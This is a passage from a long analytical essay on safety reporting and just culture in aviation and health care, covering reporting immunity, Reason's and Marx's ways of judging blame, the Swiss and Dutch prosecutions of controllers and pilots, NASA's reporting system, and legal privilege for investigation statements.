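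The law that protected people who reported also made reporting compulsory and made silence an offence. In the earlier rule, C − B < p × D, it lowered C, the harm from reporting, and raised D, the penalty for being caught staying silent. Both changes push people toward reporting. Christensen listed four influences on whether someone files a report: what they expect to gain, what they fear, whether they know the system and whether it is easy to use. The Danish air traffic control company worked on all four. It briefed its controllers at length, let them report from any computer, and set up a department of investigators who told each controller what had come of their report. A controller who began reporting in 2002 might have been responding to any of these changes.

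The rise lasted. Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so a brief burst of enthusiasm is an unlikely explanation. In Christensen's figures, reported runway incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, and then fell to 9 in 2006. The increase was probably due to better reporting, but the later fall looks more like a real improvement, since total reporting across Danish aviation held steady.

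### The American promise of immunity

The FAA had removed punishment from one kind of report more than 30 years earlier and later restored it. It had invited voluntary reports of near midair collisions since 1959. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency explained that many incidents might be going unreported because pilots and controllers feared enforcement action. It promised that for one year it would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation. It would also withhold the report and the names in it from the public on written request.

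The FAA later extended its promise of immunity to the end of 1971. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explained that the agency wanted to measure the effect of safety changes based on the first year's reports. In January 1972, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) told pilots that the immunity had ended. The agency still wanted their reports and said its response would be corrective rather than disciplinary.

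The promise had a clear start and a clear end, so it could have been an excellent natural experiment if counts of reports were available for the period. None of the three circulars gives a count, and the annual series that Moore presented to Congress begins only in 1973. The circulars are good evidence that the regulator itself believed fear was suppressing reports, but they do not show how many reports the promise brought in or how many were lost when it ended.

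Counts from those years would also need careful reading, because immunity gives people a new reason to report. A pilot who thinks he may have broken a rule can file a report to protect himself from punishment. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, objected to this in 1979, when NASA was running a later reporting system with a similar promise. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) quotes his complaint that at least one airline had given pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond was worried about enforcement and saw these reports as an abuse. They are still useful for learning about near misses, whatever the pilot's motive, but they mean that a rise in reports under immunity comes partly from pilots protecting themselves.

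The promise also depended on trust in whoever made it. According to Eisenbraun, pilots' and other aviation groups believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from the near-miss study. When the agency offered a limited waiver of punishment for a broader programme in 1975, most of these groups opposed it.

### Two convictions in health care

In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of six-year-old Jack Adcock at Leicester Royal Infirmary. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide for giving a patient the wrong drug, a mistake she had admitted straight away. Many doctors and nurses warned that such verdicts would make hospital staff hide their errors.

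These warnings are plausible, but they are predictions from people with a stake in the outcome. A change in the number of hospital reports after either verdict would neither confirm nor refute them. Researchers could test them better by splitting errors as Edmondson did, comparing those that staff volunteer with those that chart review finds, before and after a conviction, in the affected place and in a similar unaffected one. If the verdict frightened people, volunteered errors should fall while errors in the charts stay about level.

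### Pilots who trust the policy and still keep quiet

Researchers can also ask people directly what they have held back. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law recognises just culture, and compared them with an earlier study's sample of pilots from Australia, where the law had no equivalent.

| | Pilots based in Europe | Pilots based in Australia |
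|---|---|---|
| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Had failed to report safety information, or had under-reported it | 33% | 53% |

Supporters of legal protection would expect a difference in this direction. But the two groups also differ in their airlines, regulators and unions, and they answered at different times. The researchers say it is unknown whether the law affected trust or reporting. Pilots who choose to fill in an online safety questionnaire may also be unusually interested in safety.

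Only 16% of the European pilots did not say they trusted their airline's policy, yet 33% had held something back. Even if all of that 16% had held something back, at least 17% of the pilots surveyed must have done so despite saying they trusted the policy. Some may have done so years earlier, before they came to trust their airline, but fear of punishment is still unlikely to explain every case.

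*Drawing the Line*, a paper by the psychologist Hudson in the records of the Dutch parliament, gives some of the other reasons people don't report. Senior professionals find it embarrassing to admit a mistake, even a harmless one. People may also hesitate to report a close colleague or someone with power over them, and some see no point in reporting because they expect nothing to change. Hudson was arguing for a Danish-style law but did not claim that it would deal with all of these. Immunity does not make a mistake less embarrassing to admit, and it would make little difference to a pilot whose last three reports went unanswered.

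### What people leave out when they do report

There is far more evidence on how many reports people file than on how truthful those reports are. Frightened workers could file as many reports as before but leave out everything important. In 1968 the FAA noted that even pilots who reported near misses had not always provided meaningful information, and Houtman wrote that after the Schiphol case controllers reported only when they felt comfortable that the report would harm nobody. Compulsory reporting may hide this problem, because a pilot can comply with the law by giving a date, an altitude and a bland sentence.

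William Reynard, who directed NASA's reporting system, similarly argued in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that compulsory systems may collect more reports but that the reports tend to be superficial. His own system was voluntary and confidential, so he had a reason to prefer that kind. By his account, it had received over 297,000 reports in 19 years, more than 70% of them involved human error, and most of the people who wrote them frankly admitted their own mistakes. This is some evidence about the content of reports, but NASA usually had nothing to check the admissions against. People with a mistake to admit also had the strongest reason to write a report, because it could protect them from a penalty.

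Hudson describes research by Trommelen in 1990 at a petrochemical company, where the near misses that workers reported had different causes from the actual accidents. In their reports, workers paid more attention to hardware and design, and less to organisation and conflicting goals. Hudson's explanation is that they reported what they thought someone could fix and accepted the rest as part of life. Fear could produce the same pattern, since workers can report a faulty valve without accusing anyone, but reporting that two targets cannot both be met may mean accusing the manager who set them.

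## Just-culture policies and the line between error and offence

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason proposed a just culture, in which people feel safe to report and also know which acts will still be punished. He thought that promising never to punish anyone, even to get fuller reports, was neither feasible nor desirable. Some unsafe acts are sabotage, drug abuse or recklessness, and workers who see colleagues get away with them lose respect for the disciplinary system. But he found it just as unacceptable to punish every error regardless of its cause, and guessed that 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

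### From Reason to European law

Reason's chapter mentions David Marx, an aircraft engineer with a recent law degree. Marx had complained that airlines and regulators offered so many kinds of amnesty that "the individual employee needs to be a lawyer" to know whether it was safe to come forward. Four years later, Marx brought the idea of a just culture to American hospital managers in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001).

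Marx preferred to judge people by the risk they knew they were taking, and he first had to argue against the policies that hospitals already had. One hospital in Texas judged nurses largely by outcome. A medication error earned a nurse 5 points if the patient came to no harm and 70 if the patient died, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. A careful nurse might therefore have to leave after one patient's death, even though a nurse who made an error while drunk might stay if the patient was unharmed. Other employers punished anyone who knowingly broke a rule. Marx pointed out that one US airline had found knowing violations in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and that most were shortcuts the whole workforce had slipped into.

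The EU defined just culture in law in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers incident reporting in civil aviation. Under this definition, front-line staff are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Eurocontrol had used almost the same words in 2006. A later article of the regulation, reproduced in *European Union Regulations*, withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and for "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk".

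These two passages can lead to different judgments of the same act. A technician who takes a shortcut that everyone in the hangar takes has committed a wilful violation, in the ordinary sense of the words. But if nobody there thinks the shortcut is dangerous, it is hard to say that he disregarded an obvious risk.

### One near miss, judged twice

Reason drew up a decision tree for sorting unsafe acts by how much blame they deserve. A manager works through its questions in order and stops at the first answer that settles how blameworthy the act was.

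| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | Sabotage or similar | Continue |
| Had they taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? | Substance abuse, less serious if they took it for a medical condition | Continue |
| Did they knowingly break a safe operating procedure? | Possible reckless violation if the procedure was workable; otherwise the system induced it | Continue |
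| Might a comparable colleague have done the same? | Blameless, though a history of unsafe acts may call for training or counselling | Continue |
| Were there gaps in their training, selection or experience? | Largely blameless error induced by the system | Possible negligent error |

In the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, the manager imagines someone with similar qualifications in the same situation, knowing only what the operator knew at the time. If that person would probably have done the same, blame serves no purpose. Reason also suggested asking the operator's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

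A person can fail the test without being mainly to blame. A technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London would have failed it, because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But he had largely taught himself, with little supervision, and Reason put most of the responsibility on the system.

Marx's method has fewer steps. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that a person has come to see as acceptable, such as when a nurse skips a second identity check on a patient they know. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way. Marx would respond to human error mainly by improving the system. For at-risk behaviour he would add coaching,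 and he would punish reckless behaviour whether or not anyone came to harm.

Suppose a controller clears one jet to take off and soon after clears another on a runway that crosses the first. The second crew sees the danger and brakes, and nobody is hurt. Tower rules require controllers to look at the crossing point before giving the second clearance. The recording proves that the controller gave both clearances, but there could be several explanations.

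| What the controller was thinking | Reason's tree | Marx's categories |
|---|---|---|
| He looked, but had forgotten the first jet and did not notice it | Blameless, if his peers might have done the same | Human error |
| He skipped the look, as most of his colleagues do, because he assumed the first jet had passed | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behaviour |
| He looked, saw that it would be close and took the chance to save a minute | Possible negligent error, if he broke no rule | Reckless behaviour |

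Both methods excuse the controller who forgot. For the one who skipped the visual check, Reason's tree can lead to a harsher judgement, because it treats knowingly breaking a workable rule as serious, while Marx would ask whether the controller realised that skipping the check was dangerous. Marx's method can be harsher on the controller who took a chance, who knowingly put two aircraft at risk but may have obeyed every written rule. If he did, the tree leads to negligence at most.

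A sensible manager could narrow these gaps. Reason put "possible" before both serious verdicts, and thought something like the substitution test also had a role in judging violations. But if most controllers skip the look the rule requires, one manager may conclude that the rule is unworkable and another that the whole tower has grown careless, and the tree does not settle which of them is right.

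A previous incident makes the judgement harder still. In *Justice & Safety* (2013), an issue of Eurocontrol's safety magazine HindSight, the editor Tzvetomir Blajev describes a real controller who had nearly the same crossing-runway incident twice in about five years. Blajev estimated that the controller had given about 100,000 good departure clearances in between, and concluded that single incidents are rarely good evidence of a person's competence. On Reason's tree, too, a bad record is a reason for training or a change of job, but does not make the latest error more blameworthy.

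### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker argued in the article *Just culture* (2008) that no procedure can locate the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts, because blame is a judgement people make afterwards, not a property of the act. Somebody has to decide what the operator intended, whether a departure from procedure was a violation or a reasonable way to get the work done, and whether the training was deficient or normal for the industry. Dekker concluded that who draws the line matters more than where it lies. An earlier EU directive required states not to prosecute people over their incident reports except for gross negligence, but left each state's courts to define it.

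A Dutch case provides some evidence that people disagree about how to treat the same conduct. A light aircraft flew low past a gliding field and had to swerve to avoid a glider being winched into the air. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium*, prosecutors described the case to more than 100 members and guests of a national flying association and asked what they would do. Among those who answered, 35% chose a fine, 35% a conditional dismissal, 23% a flying ban and 7% an outright dismissal. The official guideline pointed to a court summons and a ban, but the prosecutor considered the pilot's experience and clean record and offered him a settlement of €1,000.

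These people all knew about flying and had heard the same facts, so the spread in their answers supports Dekker. But nobody chose prison and few wanted to drop the case, so they mostly agreed in rejecting the extremes. Dekker's claim that no act is inherently blameworthy is stronger than he needs. Almost anyone would discipline a controller who came to work drunk. His argument is strongest for cases in between, such as the skipped look.

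Lawmakers are unlikely to remove this middle ground with a better definition. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University, concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. The European Commission's evaluation of the 2014 regulation also reports difficulties in applying its just-culture provisions. Guidance from the EU's railway agency, ERA (2022), partly addresses Dekker's point by asking companies to set out how they identify unacceptable behaviour and who takes part in the process.

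Dekker considered several candidates for deciding whether an act was an error or an offence, and found a weakness in each. A prosecutor based at the aviation regulator would understand flying, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident and have an interest in blaming a pilot. A professional board also knows the work, but may sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation. Inside a company, he wanted people from the same trade to have a say, and someone other than the operator's direct manager to handle the incident first.

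In his article for HindSight, he also proposed accountability through restorative justice, in which the response to a harmful act should repair the harm rather than hurt the offender, as retributive justice requires. Colleagues and others affected talk with the operator, the employer supports an operator distressed by what happened, and everyone works out what needs to change and who will change it. In the invented tower, the controller might explain why people skip the look and then help design a check that takes less time.

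A restorative approach could produce better accounts, since a controller has less reason to slant his story if nobody is going to sort it into a category. Dekker and other researchers reported in 2022 that such an approach had improved the experience of staff involved in incidents, the inclusion of those affected and the quality of the recommendations. They did not report whether the accounts were accurate. A restorative process also can't do much for candour if a prosecutor may still charge the controller, and it gives a manager little help with someone who takes part willingly and then repeats the act.

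### The case for keeping some fear

In 1996 a fire brought down a ValuJet airliner and killed all 110 people on board, after maintenance workers had failed to put safety caps on oxygen generators that went into its cargo hold. Dekker quotes the editor of *Aviation Week*, who backed the prosecutors and wrote that there "has to be some fear" of prosecution for people who do not do their jobs correctly. Marx quotes a more careful version of this argument from the American Law Institute, which holds that people who know they can be punished even for harm they cause inadvertently have an additional motive to take care before they act.

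Victims and their families also object that a scheme to protect operators can keep the truth from them. Dekker concedes that stronger protection for reports can shut out patients and relatives who only want to know what happened. Other critics suspect that professionals are asking for an exemption from laws that apply to everyone else.

Nienhuis, who prosecuted the Schiphol case, still defends it. At the Dutch symposium, Nienhuis said that air traffic control had been trying to keep the police and the courts out altogether, and compared the near miss to the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two 747s collided on a runway and 583 people died. In Nienhuis's view, the prosecution was a start for just culture because it forced the organisation to take responsibility for its incidents.

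Supporters of just culture reply that they have never asked for immunity for serious fault. The Flight Safety Foundation, for example, objects only to prosecutions for honest mistakes. Every organisation Marx knew of would discipline a reckless employee, even those that called themselves blame-free. Supporters also argue that the threat of punishment can't prevent forgetting and can keep people from admitting that they forgot. This argument is persuasive for momentary lapses but less so for the ValuJet caps, since a worker who fears prosecution might well check that they are there.

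Someone has to find out whether a fault was serious, and the best evidence of what an operator was thinking is often the operator's own account. If only the employer hears that account, a victim's family has to trust a company that may itself be at fault. A just-culture policy is easier to defend when an outsider can check how the company classified the case.

### Three Swiss controllers

In Switzerland, air traffic controllers could comply with their employer's just-culture policy and still be tried in a criminal court. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, does not discipline staff for mistakes that are neither intentional nor grossly negligent, according to ATC Network's *Air traffic controller found guilty by Bülach District Court*. But the penal code allows up to three years in prison for negligently endangering public traffic, and Müller (2020) writes in *Just Culture im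 Strafrecht* that Swiss courts hardly ever tolerate even very slight negligence.

In March 2011, two airliners began taking off on crossing runways at Zurich, until one crew noticed and stopped. The controller, Fabian Hummel, reported the incident voluntarily. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023), which he co-wrote, describes what followed. Prosecutors used the published safety investigation to charge him in 2014. His case was one of three that reached the country's highest court, and nobody was hurt in any of the incidents.

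| Incident | First judgment | Later judgments | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two airliners on crossing runways, Zurich, 2011 | Acquittal, 2016 | Conviction, 2018 | Acquittal, 2019 |
| Airliner and light aircraft, Zurich, 2012 | Conviction, 2019 | Acquittal, 2021 | Acquittal stood, 2022 |
| Two Ryanair flights confused, one sent too close to another airliner, 2013 | Conviction, 2018 | None | Conviction upheld, 2019 |

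Shahidi (2019), in *Criminalizing Accidents and Incidents Threatens Aviation Safety*, counted three convictions of Swiss controllers within a year. The only one that was upheld involved a Ryanair pilot who had asked to climb without giving his call sign. The controller did not ask for it and cleared a different Ryanair flight to climb. According to 1815.ch's *Abstände zwischen Flugzeugen nicht eingehalten*, this was the first time Switzerland's highest court had confirmed a controller's conviction. The lower court had imposed a suspended fine of 18,000 francs.

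The acquittals support just culture less than they appear to. Hummel's rested mainly on how much danger he had caused, and in *6B_427/2021* (2022) the Swiss Federal Supreme Court found no concrete danger in the 2012 incident either. The court did find one in the Ryanair case. How close two aircraft come after a mistake depends partly on luck, so this reasoning is closer to judging by outcome than to the approach of Reason and Marx, who would ask what the controller knew and what his colleagues might have done.

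The process itself was a heavy penalty for Hummel, who lost his tower duties within weeks of the incident and was not fully qualified there again until the end of 2021. He had volunteered the original report, but he could speak less openly while prosecutors were deciding whether to charge him, and he and his lawyer avoided revealing too much of their defence. Meanwhile, the airport and Skyguide made 21 changes, including improving conflict alarms and moving most equipment test flights to the night, which suggests that factors other than Hummel's own judgement caused much of the problem.

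### Dutch prosecutors who know the trade

The Netherlands still allows prosecution but assigns it to people who know aviation. The Public Prosecution Service has had an aviation portfolio since 1984, and a specialist centre now handles cases from the whole country. Confidential incident reports go to a bureau in the transport inspectorate, which forwards them only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors and people from the industry discuss borderline cases together.

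The organisation whose controllers stood trial after the Schiphol incident now tells prosecutors about serious incidents itself, and the prosecutors wait for the results of its internal investigation. Its safety manager, Job Brüggen, recalled that controllers refused to report incidents after the trial, and that one said he was not going to "write myself a ticket". He says that relations have since improved greatly. Both sides were speaking at the launch of the prosecutors' new centre, where they had reason to be polite, but an organisation that volunteers its serious incidents to prosecutors must have some confidence in how they will respond.

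Dutch prosecutors also take an operator's openness into account. One private pilot had nearly hit another aircraft, and prosecutors considered his flying grossly negligent, but they dropped the case on condition that he tell his flying club what he had learned. Dekker recommends a similar outcome. Another pilot, accused of cutting across the traffic at Hilversum airfield, first told police that nothing had happened. Five months later he said he had hit a bird, and brought written statements from witnesses who claimed to have wiped off the blood. His story was discredited when the witnesses were questioned. The prosecutor had earlier offered to settle for €1,000, but the judge fined him €2,000, half of it suspended.

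Rewarding openness encourages people to tell the truth, but also to sound sorry. A prosecutor can check a report of a bird strike against radio recordings and witnesses, but will find it much harder to check whether a pilot who says he has learned his lesson believes he did anything wrong.

### Who gets the benefit in the United States

A policy can also cover some of the people involved in a flight much better than others. James Norman's *Whether Report?* draws on about 400 survey responses from American pilots, dispatchers (who plan and monitor flights from the ground), air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, along with hour-long follow-up interviews. It found that just culture had largely failed to spread beyond pilots and dispatchers. A pilot who reports a mistake may get a debriefing or extra time in a simulator. Controllers and maintenance staff said almost unanimously that their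 programmes offered little help of this kind, and that any response was often punitive or felt like it.

Maintenance workers have particular reasons to worry about blame. Thirty or more technicians may work on an aircraft during a major overhaul, but one person signs off the work. Airlines also outsource much of their maintenance, so contractors' staff may fear that reporting a mistake will lose their employer the contract.

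Norman adjusted the number of reports NASA received in 2022 for the size of each workforce, and estimated under-reporting at about 96% for maintenance, 50% for controllers and 32% for dispatchers. These figures are rough at best, because they seem to treat the pilots' rate as normal, and a technician may meet fewer reportable events than a pilot. Norman is also an airline pilot who works with the pilots' union, and his respondents chose to take part. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap for maintenance, because it is so large. Controllers were more willing to report than their low opinion of the policy would suggest, so willingness to report also depends on other things.

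One controller told Norman that he reviews the recordings of an event himself before reporting it, because he does not trust the review committee to tell him what it finds. This probably makes his report more accurate about times and distances, but it would also let a less honest colleague tailor his account to match the recordings.

### The advantage of having forgotten

A just-culture policy lowers the cost of an account only if the account describes the right kind of mistake. Return to the controller who skipped the look at the crossing point, and suppose, with invented numbers again, that he loses 2 if his managers accept that he looked and failed to notice the first jet, and 20 if he admits that he never looked. If he lies and someone disproves it, he loses 38. With q as the chance of that, lying costs him less on average when

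2 × (1 − q) + 38 × q < 20

which is true whenever q is below 50%. A camera in the tower might show which way he was facing, but few records could show whether he had forgotten the jet or had decided not to bother. The policy depends on exactly the fact that is hardest to check. Under a harsher policy that took 20 from him either way, he would gain nothing by calling a shortcut a lapse, although he would have more reason to report nothing at all.

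The best wording for an operator who skipped a check depends on who will judge him. Under Reason's tree it helps to say that everyone skips the check or that the rule is unworkable, while under Marx's categories it helps to say that he saw no danger. Any of these claims may be true, and he may come to believe the one he makes even if it was not true at the time.

In 2001, Marx illustrated the problem with a hospital worker who drew a patient's blood, then turned off the light so the patient could go back to sleep and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside. A nurse's unlabelled tube was lying nearby. The worker labelled that one too, and the patient received the wrong blood. Marx asked what she would have said if she had known that her employer disciplined every intentional breach of procedure. She might have reported that she followed the procedure and did not know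 how the mix-up happened, and the hospital would then have looked for a flaw in a bedside check that she never made.

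## Immunity, confidentiality and privileged statements

A just-culture policy binds the employer that adopts it, but not prosecutors or plaintiffs' lawyers. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore tried to limit what anyone can do with a person's account of an incident. They have four main tools, and people often call all of them "immunity" even though each removes a different fear.

Under a waiver of penalty, an authority promises not to punish the reported mistake. Use immunity is narrower. It stops a prosecutor from using a person's statement against them, but not from relying on other evidence. Confidentiality keeps the person's identity from those who might punish or embarrass them, usually by removing names. Privilege keeps the statement out of court, wholly or partly.

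Suppose the hospital worker who labelled the wrong blood tube tells a safety investigator what she did. If her employer has waived punishment, it cannot dismiss her for the mistake. If she has use immunity, a prosecutor could still charge her, but would have to prove the case from the tubes, the ward's records and other witnesses. If the investigator removes her name, her manager may read that someone labelled tubes away from the bedside and still guess who it was if only one person drew blood that night. If her statement is privileged, the patient's family could not obtain it, but their lawyer could call her as a witness and ask her the same questions.

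| Tool | Fear it removes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of penalty | Losing a job or licence, or paying a fine, over the reported mistake | A lawsuit, or a charge from an authority that made no promise |
| Use immunity | Being convicted by one's own words | Conviction on other evidence, and often dismissal |
| Confidentiality | Being identified by an employer, a regulator or the press | Recognition from the details, or discovery by another route |
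| Privilege | Hearing the statement read out in court | Questions in court about the same events, or a judge's order to release the statement |

### NASA as a go-between

The best-known American scheme combines confidentiality with a waiver. The FAA set it up after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The programme began in April 1975. Four months later the FAA agreed to let NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, handle the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

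The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants, can send NASA a form containing a written account and a strip with their name and contact details. NASA's staff first pick out reports of crimes, which they send to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which they send to the NTSB and the FAA. They leave the names on these reports. For every other report, they can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it and keep no copy. They also delete anything in the account that could identify the sender or anyone else mentioned.

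If the FAA learns of the same event from someone else, such as a controller, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must prove, using the returned strip, that he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned of it.

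Immunity and confidentiality change how a person weighs whether to report an incident. Sending a report to NASA carries almost no risk, because the FAA never sees who sent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot who is found out faces a penalty of 30 units if he has filed no report and 5 if he has, and that the chance of being found out is 10%. His expected penalty is then 3 units if he stays silent and 0.5 if he files, so the form is worth a few minutes of his time even though he would probably never be caught.

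The scheme also avoids a problem with just-culture policies. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, so a pilot has a reason to describe a shortcut as a lapse. But the FAA decides whether the violation was inadvertent without seeing what he told NASA, so he gains nothing by slanting the report. He also has nothing to gain from being thorough, because the FAA treats filing as "indicative of a constructive attitude" and the strip proves only that he filed a report, not that it was frank or detailed.

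NASA has received reports that pilots said they were submitting for both themselves and their first officer. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, relayed NASA officials' warning that only the person named on the strip can get the waiver. NASA also preferred separate reports because several accounts of one incident give a fuller picture. A shared report would have the same weakness as the shared memory at Cruise.

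According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but a breach would probably have become public, since pilots' unions would have had strong reasons to publicise it. The exclusion of accidents is a more serious limit. The two pilots at Miami could not have used the scheme to protect themselves, and if they had written to NASA about the crash, their reports would have gone to the NTSB and the FAA with their names.

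### Two investigations of one military crash

The US armed forces protect what witnesses tell safety investigators after a crash. The courts first upheld this protection in a case about a B-25 bomber that crashed near Denver in May 1956, after one of its pilots had reported that a propeller was spinning too fast. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the manufacturer of the propeller assemblies and tried to subpoena the Air Force's accident report. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the federal appeals court in Washington held that witnesses' statements to the investigators were privileged, along with any conclusions the investigators had based on them. But the court also ordered the Secretary of the Air Force to explain why he should not let Machin question witnesses, as the government had offered to do in an earlier case.

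A later crash illustrates the arrangement that grew up around this ruling. In October 1973 the engine of an Air Force F-106B failed in flight, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, suffered severe injuries when he ejected. The Air Force opened two investigations. *United States of America, Petitioner v. Weber Aircraft Corporation, et al*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 1983 brief to the Supreme Court, describes both in detail.

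A safety board looked for the cause. Its witnesses did not take an oath, and the board encouraged them to speculate and criticise, promising to use their statements only to prevent accidents. A second board collected evidence for courts-martial, disciplinary hearings and lawsuits. It told witnesses their rights and took their testimony under oath, and its record was public. The safety board gave the second board its factual findings and a list of witnesses, but not the confidential statements, so the second board had to interview the same people itself.

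Hoover sued the companies responsible for his ejection equipment. Two of them, Weber Aircraft and Mills Manufacturing, wanted the statements that he and the airman who had rigged his parachute gave the safety board. The *Machin* ruling kept them from getting the statements through the lawsuit, so they requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in 1984. It reasoned that the act exempts internal government documents that a party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit, and that people should not be able to use a records request to get around a privilege.

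The Supreme Court assumed in the case that the privilege was valid, without deciding the point, because the companies had conceded that it covered the statements, apart from disputing whether anyone had promised confidentiality. People who cite the case as the Court's approval of the privilege therefore overstate the ruling.

The privilege protects a witness's statement but not the witness's identity. In the Eighth Circuit's *David L. Brockway, Sr., Appellee, v. Department of the Air Force* (1975), the Air Force withheld statements about another crash but gave the plaintiff the witnesses' names and addresses. The promise of confidentiality also had an exception, noted in the Air Force's own regulations, that let a defendant at a court-martial obtain earlier statements by any witness who testified against him. If a mechanic spoke in confidence about a pilot and later testified at the pilot's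 court-martial, the pilot's lawyer could therefore question him about what he had said.

Hoover's case also shows a drawback of the privilege. He was an injured pilot suing for money, and what he had told the safety board might have helped or damaged his claim. If his confidential account had differed from his sworn one, the companies could not have pointed this out to a jury. There is no evidence that the two differed, but a system that encourages people to speak more freely in private will sometimes leave a court with the less complete version.

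Civilian crews in the United States have no equivalent privilege. The Justice Department's brief acknowledged that the NTSB may release statements that witnesses give it directly, although litigants may not use the agency's reports in lawsuits over the accident. Weber Aircraft argued that the military could therefore manage without the privilege too. The government replied that the NTSB can compel people to testify, while a military safety board cannot compel outsiders such as a manufacturer's staff. This reply does not explain how the NTSB gets the witnesses it compels to be candid.

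### When an employer can order an answer

In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use statements that police officers or other public employees made under threat of losing their jobs. State investigators looking into alleged traffic-ticket fixing had warned police officers that their answers could be used against them in a criminal case, and that they could refuse to incriminate themselves but could lose their jobs for refusing. The officers answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. The Court reversed the convictions because a choice between losing one's livelihood and incriminating oneself is not free.

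The result is a form of use immunity. A city can order an officer to describe a shooting and dismiss him if he refuses, as long as it does not also require him to waive this immunity. It can also dismiss him for what his answer reveals, but prosecutors cannot use the answer to convict him of the conduct he described.

A prosecutor who cannot quote a statement could still use it to find other evidence. Suppose an officer says under orders that he threw a second gun into a canal. Police could recover the gun, and prosecutors could present it at trial without mentioning what he said. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that when the government compels testimony under a grant of immunity, the immunity must also cover evidence derived from that testimony. Prosecutors must then prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

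Prosecuting people who have given protected statements can be difficult even in a very serious case. In September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. The guards gave written statements to State Department investigators under a written promise that the statements would not be used in a criminal case. A federal judge dismissed the charges in 2009 because prosecutors and witnesses had improperly used the statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and a jury convicted four of the guards in 2014. The promise made it easier to get early accounts of the shooting but delayed the prosecution by years.

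The *Garrity* rule removes the fear of prosecution but leaves the fear of dismissal, while NASA's scheme does roughly the opposite. The rule also restrains only the government, so it does not normally apply when a private airline threatens to dismiss a pilot who will not answer its questions. An officer who must answer can still slant his answer to save his job, but prosecutors can charge him if he lies, because the immunity does not cover false statements.

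### The balancing test in Annex 13

Outside the United States, much of the protection for civilian crews goes back to Annex 13, the ICAO standard that excludes blame from safety investigations. Its 2010 edition listed records that a state should not release for any purpose other than these investigations. The list included cockpit voice and image recordings, private medical information, all statements investigators took from witnesses, and the investigators' own opinions. According to a note in the annex, people may stop giving investigators this information if it reaches disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings.

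As an exception, the annex then let the appropriate authority in each state, usually a court, order a release if it decided that the benefits outweighed the harm, at home or abroad, to that investigation or any future one. EU law uses nearly the same test and lets authorities disclose only the data strictly necessary.

Each country must write the standard into its own law, and ICAO's *Protection of Investigation Records* lists rules from states such as South Africa and Ireland, along with decisions about disclosure. Courts have used the exception, or similar ones in national law. A Scottish court released a cockpit voice recording and flight data to prosecutors in 2015, although the judge said he was not setting a precedent. An Ontario appeals court upheld the release of a voice recording for a civil suit in 2010. New Zealand's law protected such recordings only while the safety investigation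 was running.

A witness has to decide what to say before any judge has decided whether the statement can be disclosed. An investigator in a country that follows the annex can honestly tell the witness that the law protects the statement, but not that it will never reach a court.

### The Shoreham ruling

On 22 August 2015, a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show display at Shoreham, on the south coast of England. Eleven people died, but the pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. The aircraft had no flight recorder, but two cameras in the cockpit had filmed the flight.

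Sussex Police opened a criminal investigation, and the government's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) opened a separate safety investigation. The police eventually asked for some of the AAIB's material. The High Court's *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016) appears to be the first ruling in England and Wales on such a request. The transport secretary left the decision to the court but warned that disclosure could damage future safety investigations, while the pilots' union opposed disclosure outright.

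| What the police sought | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
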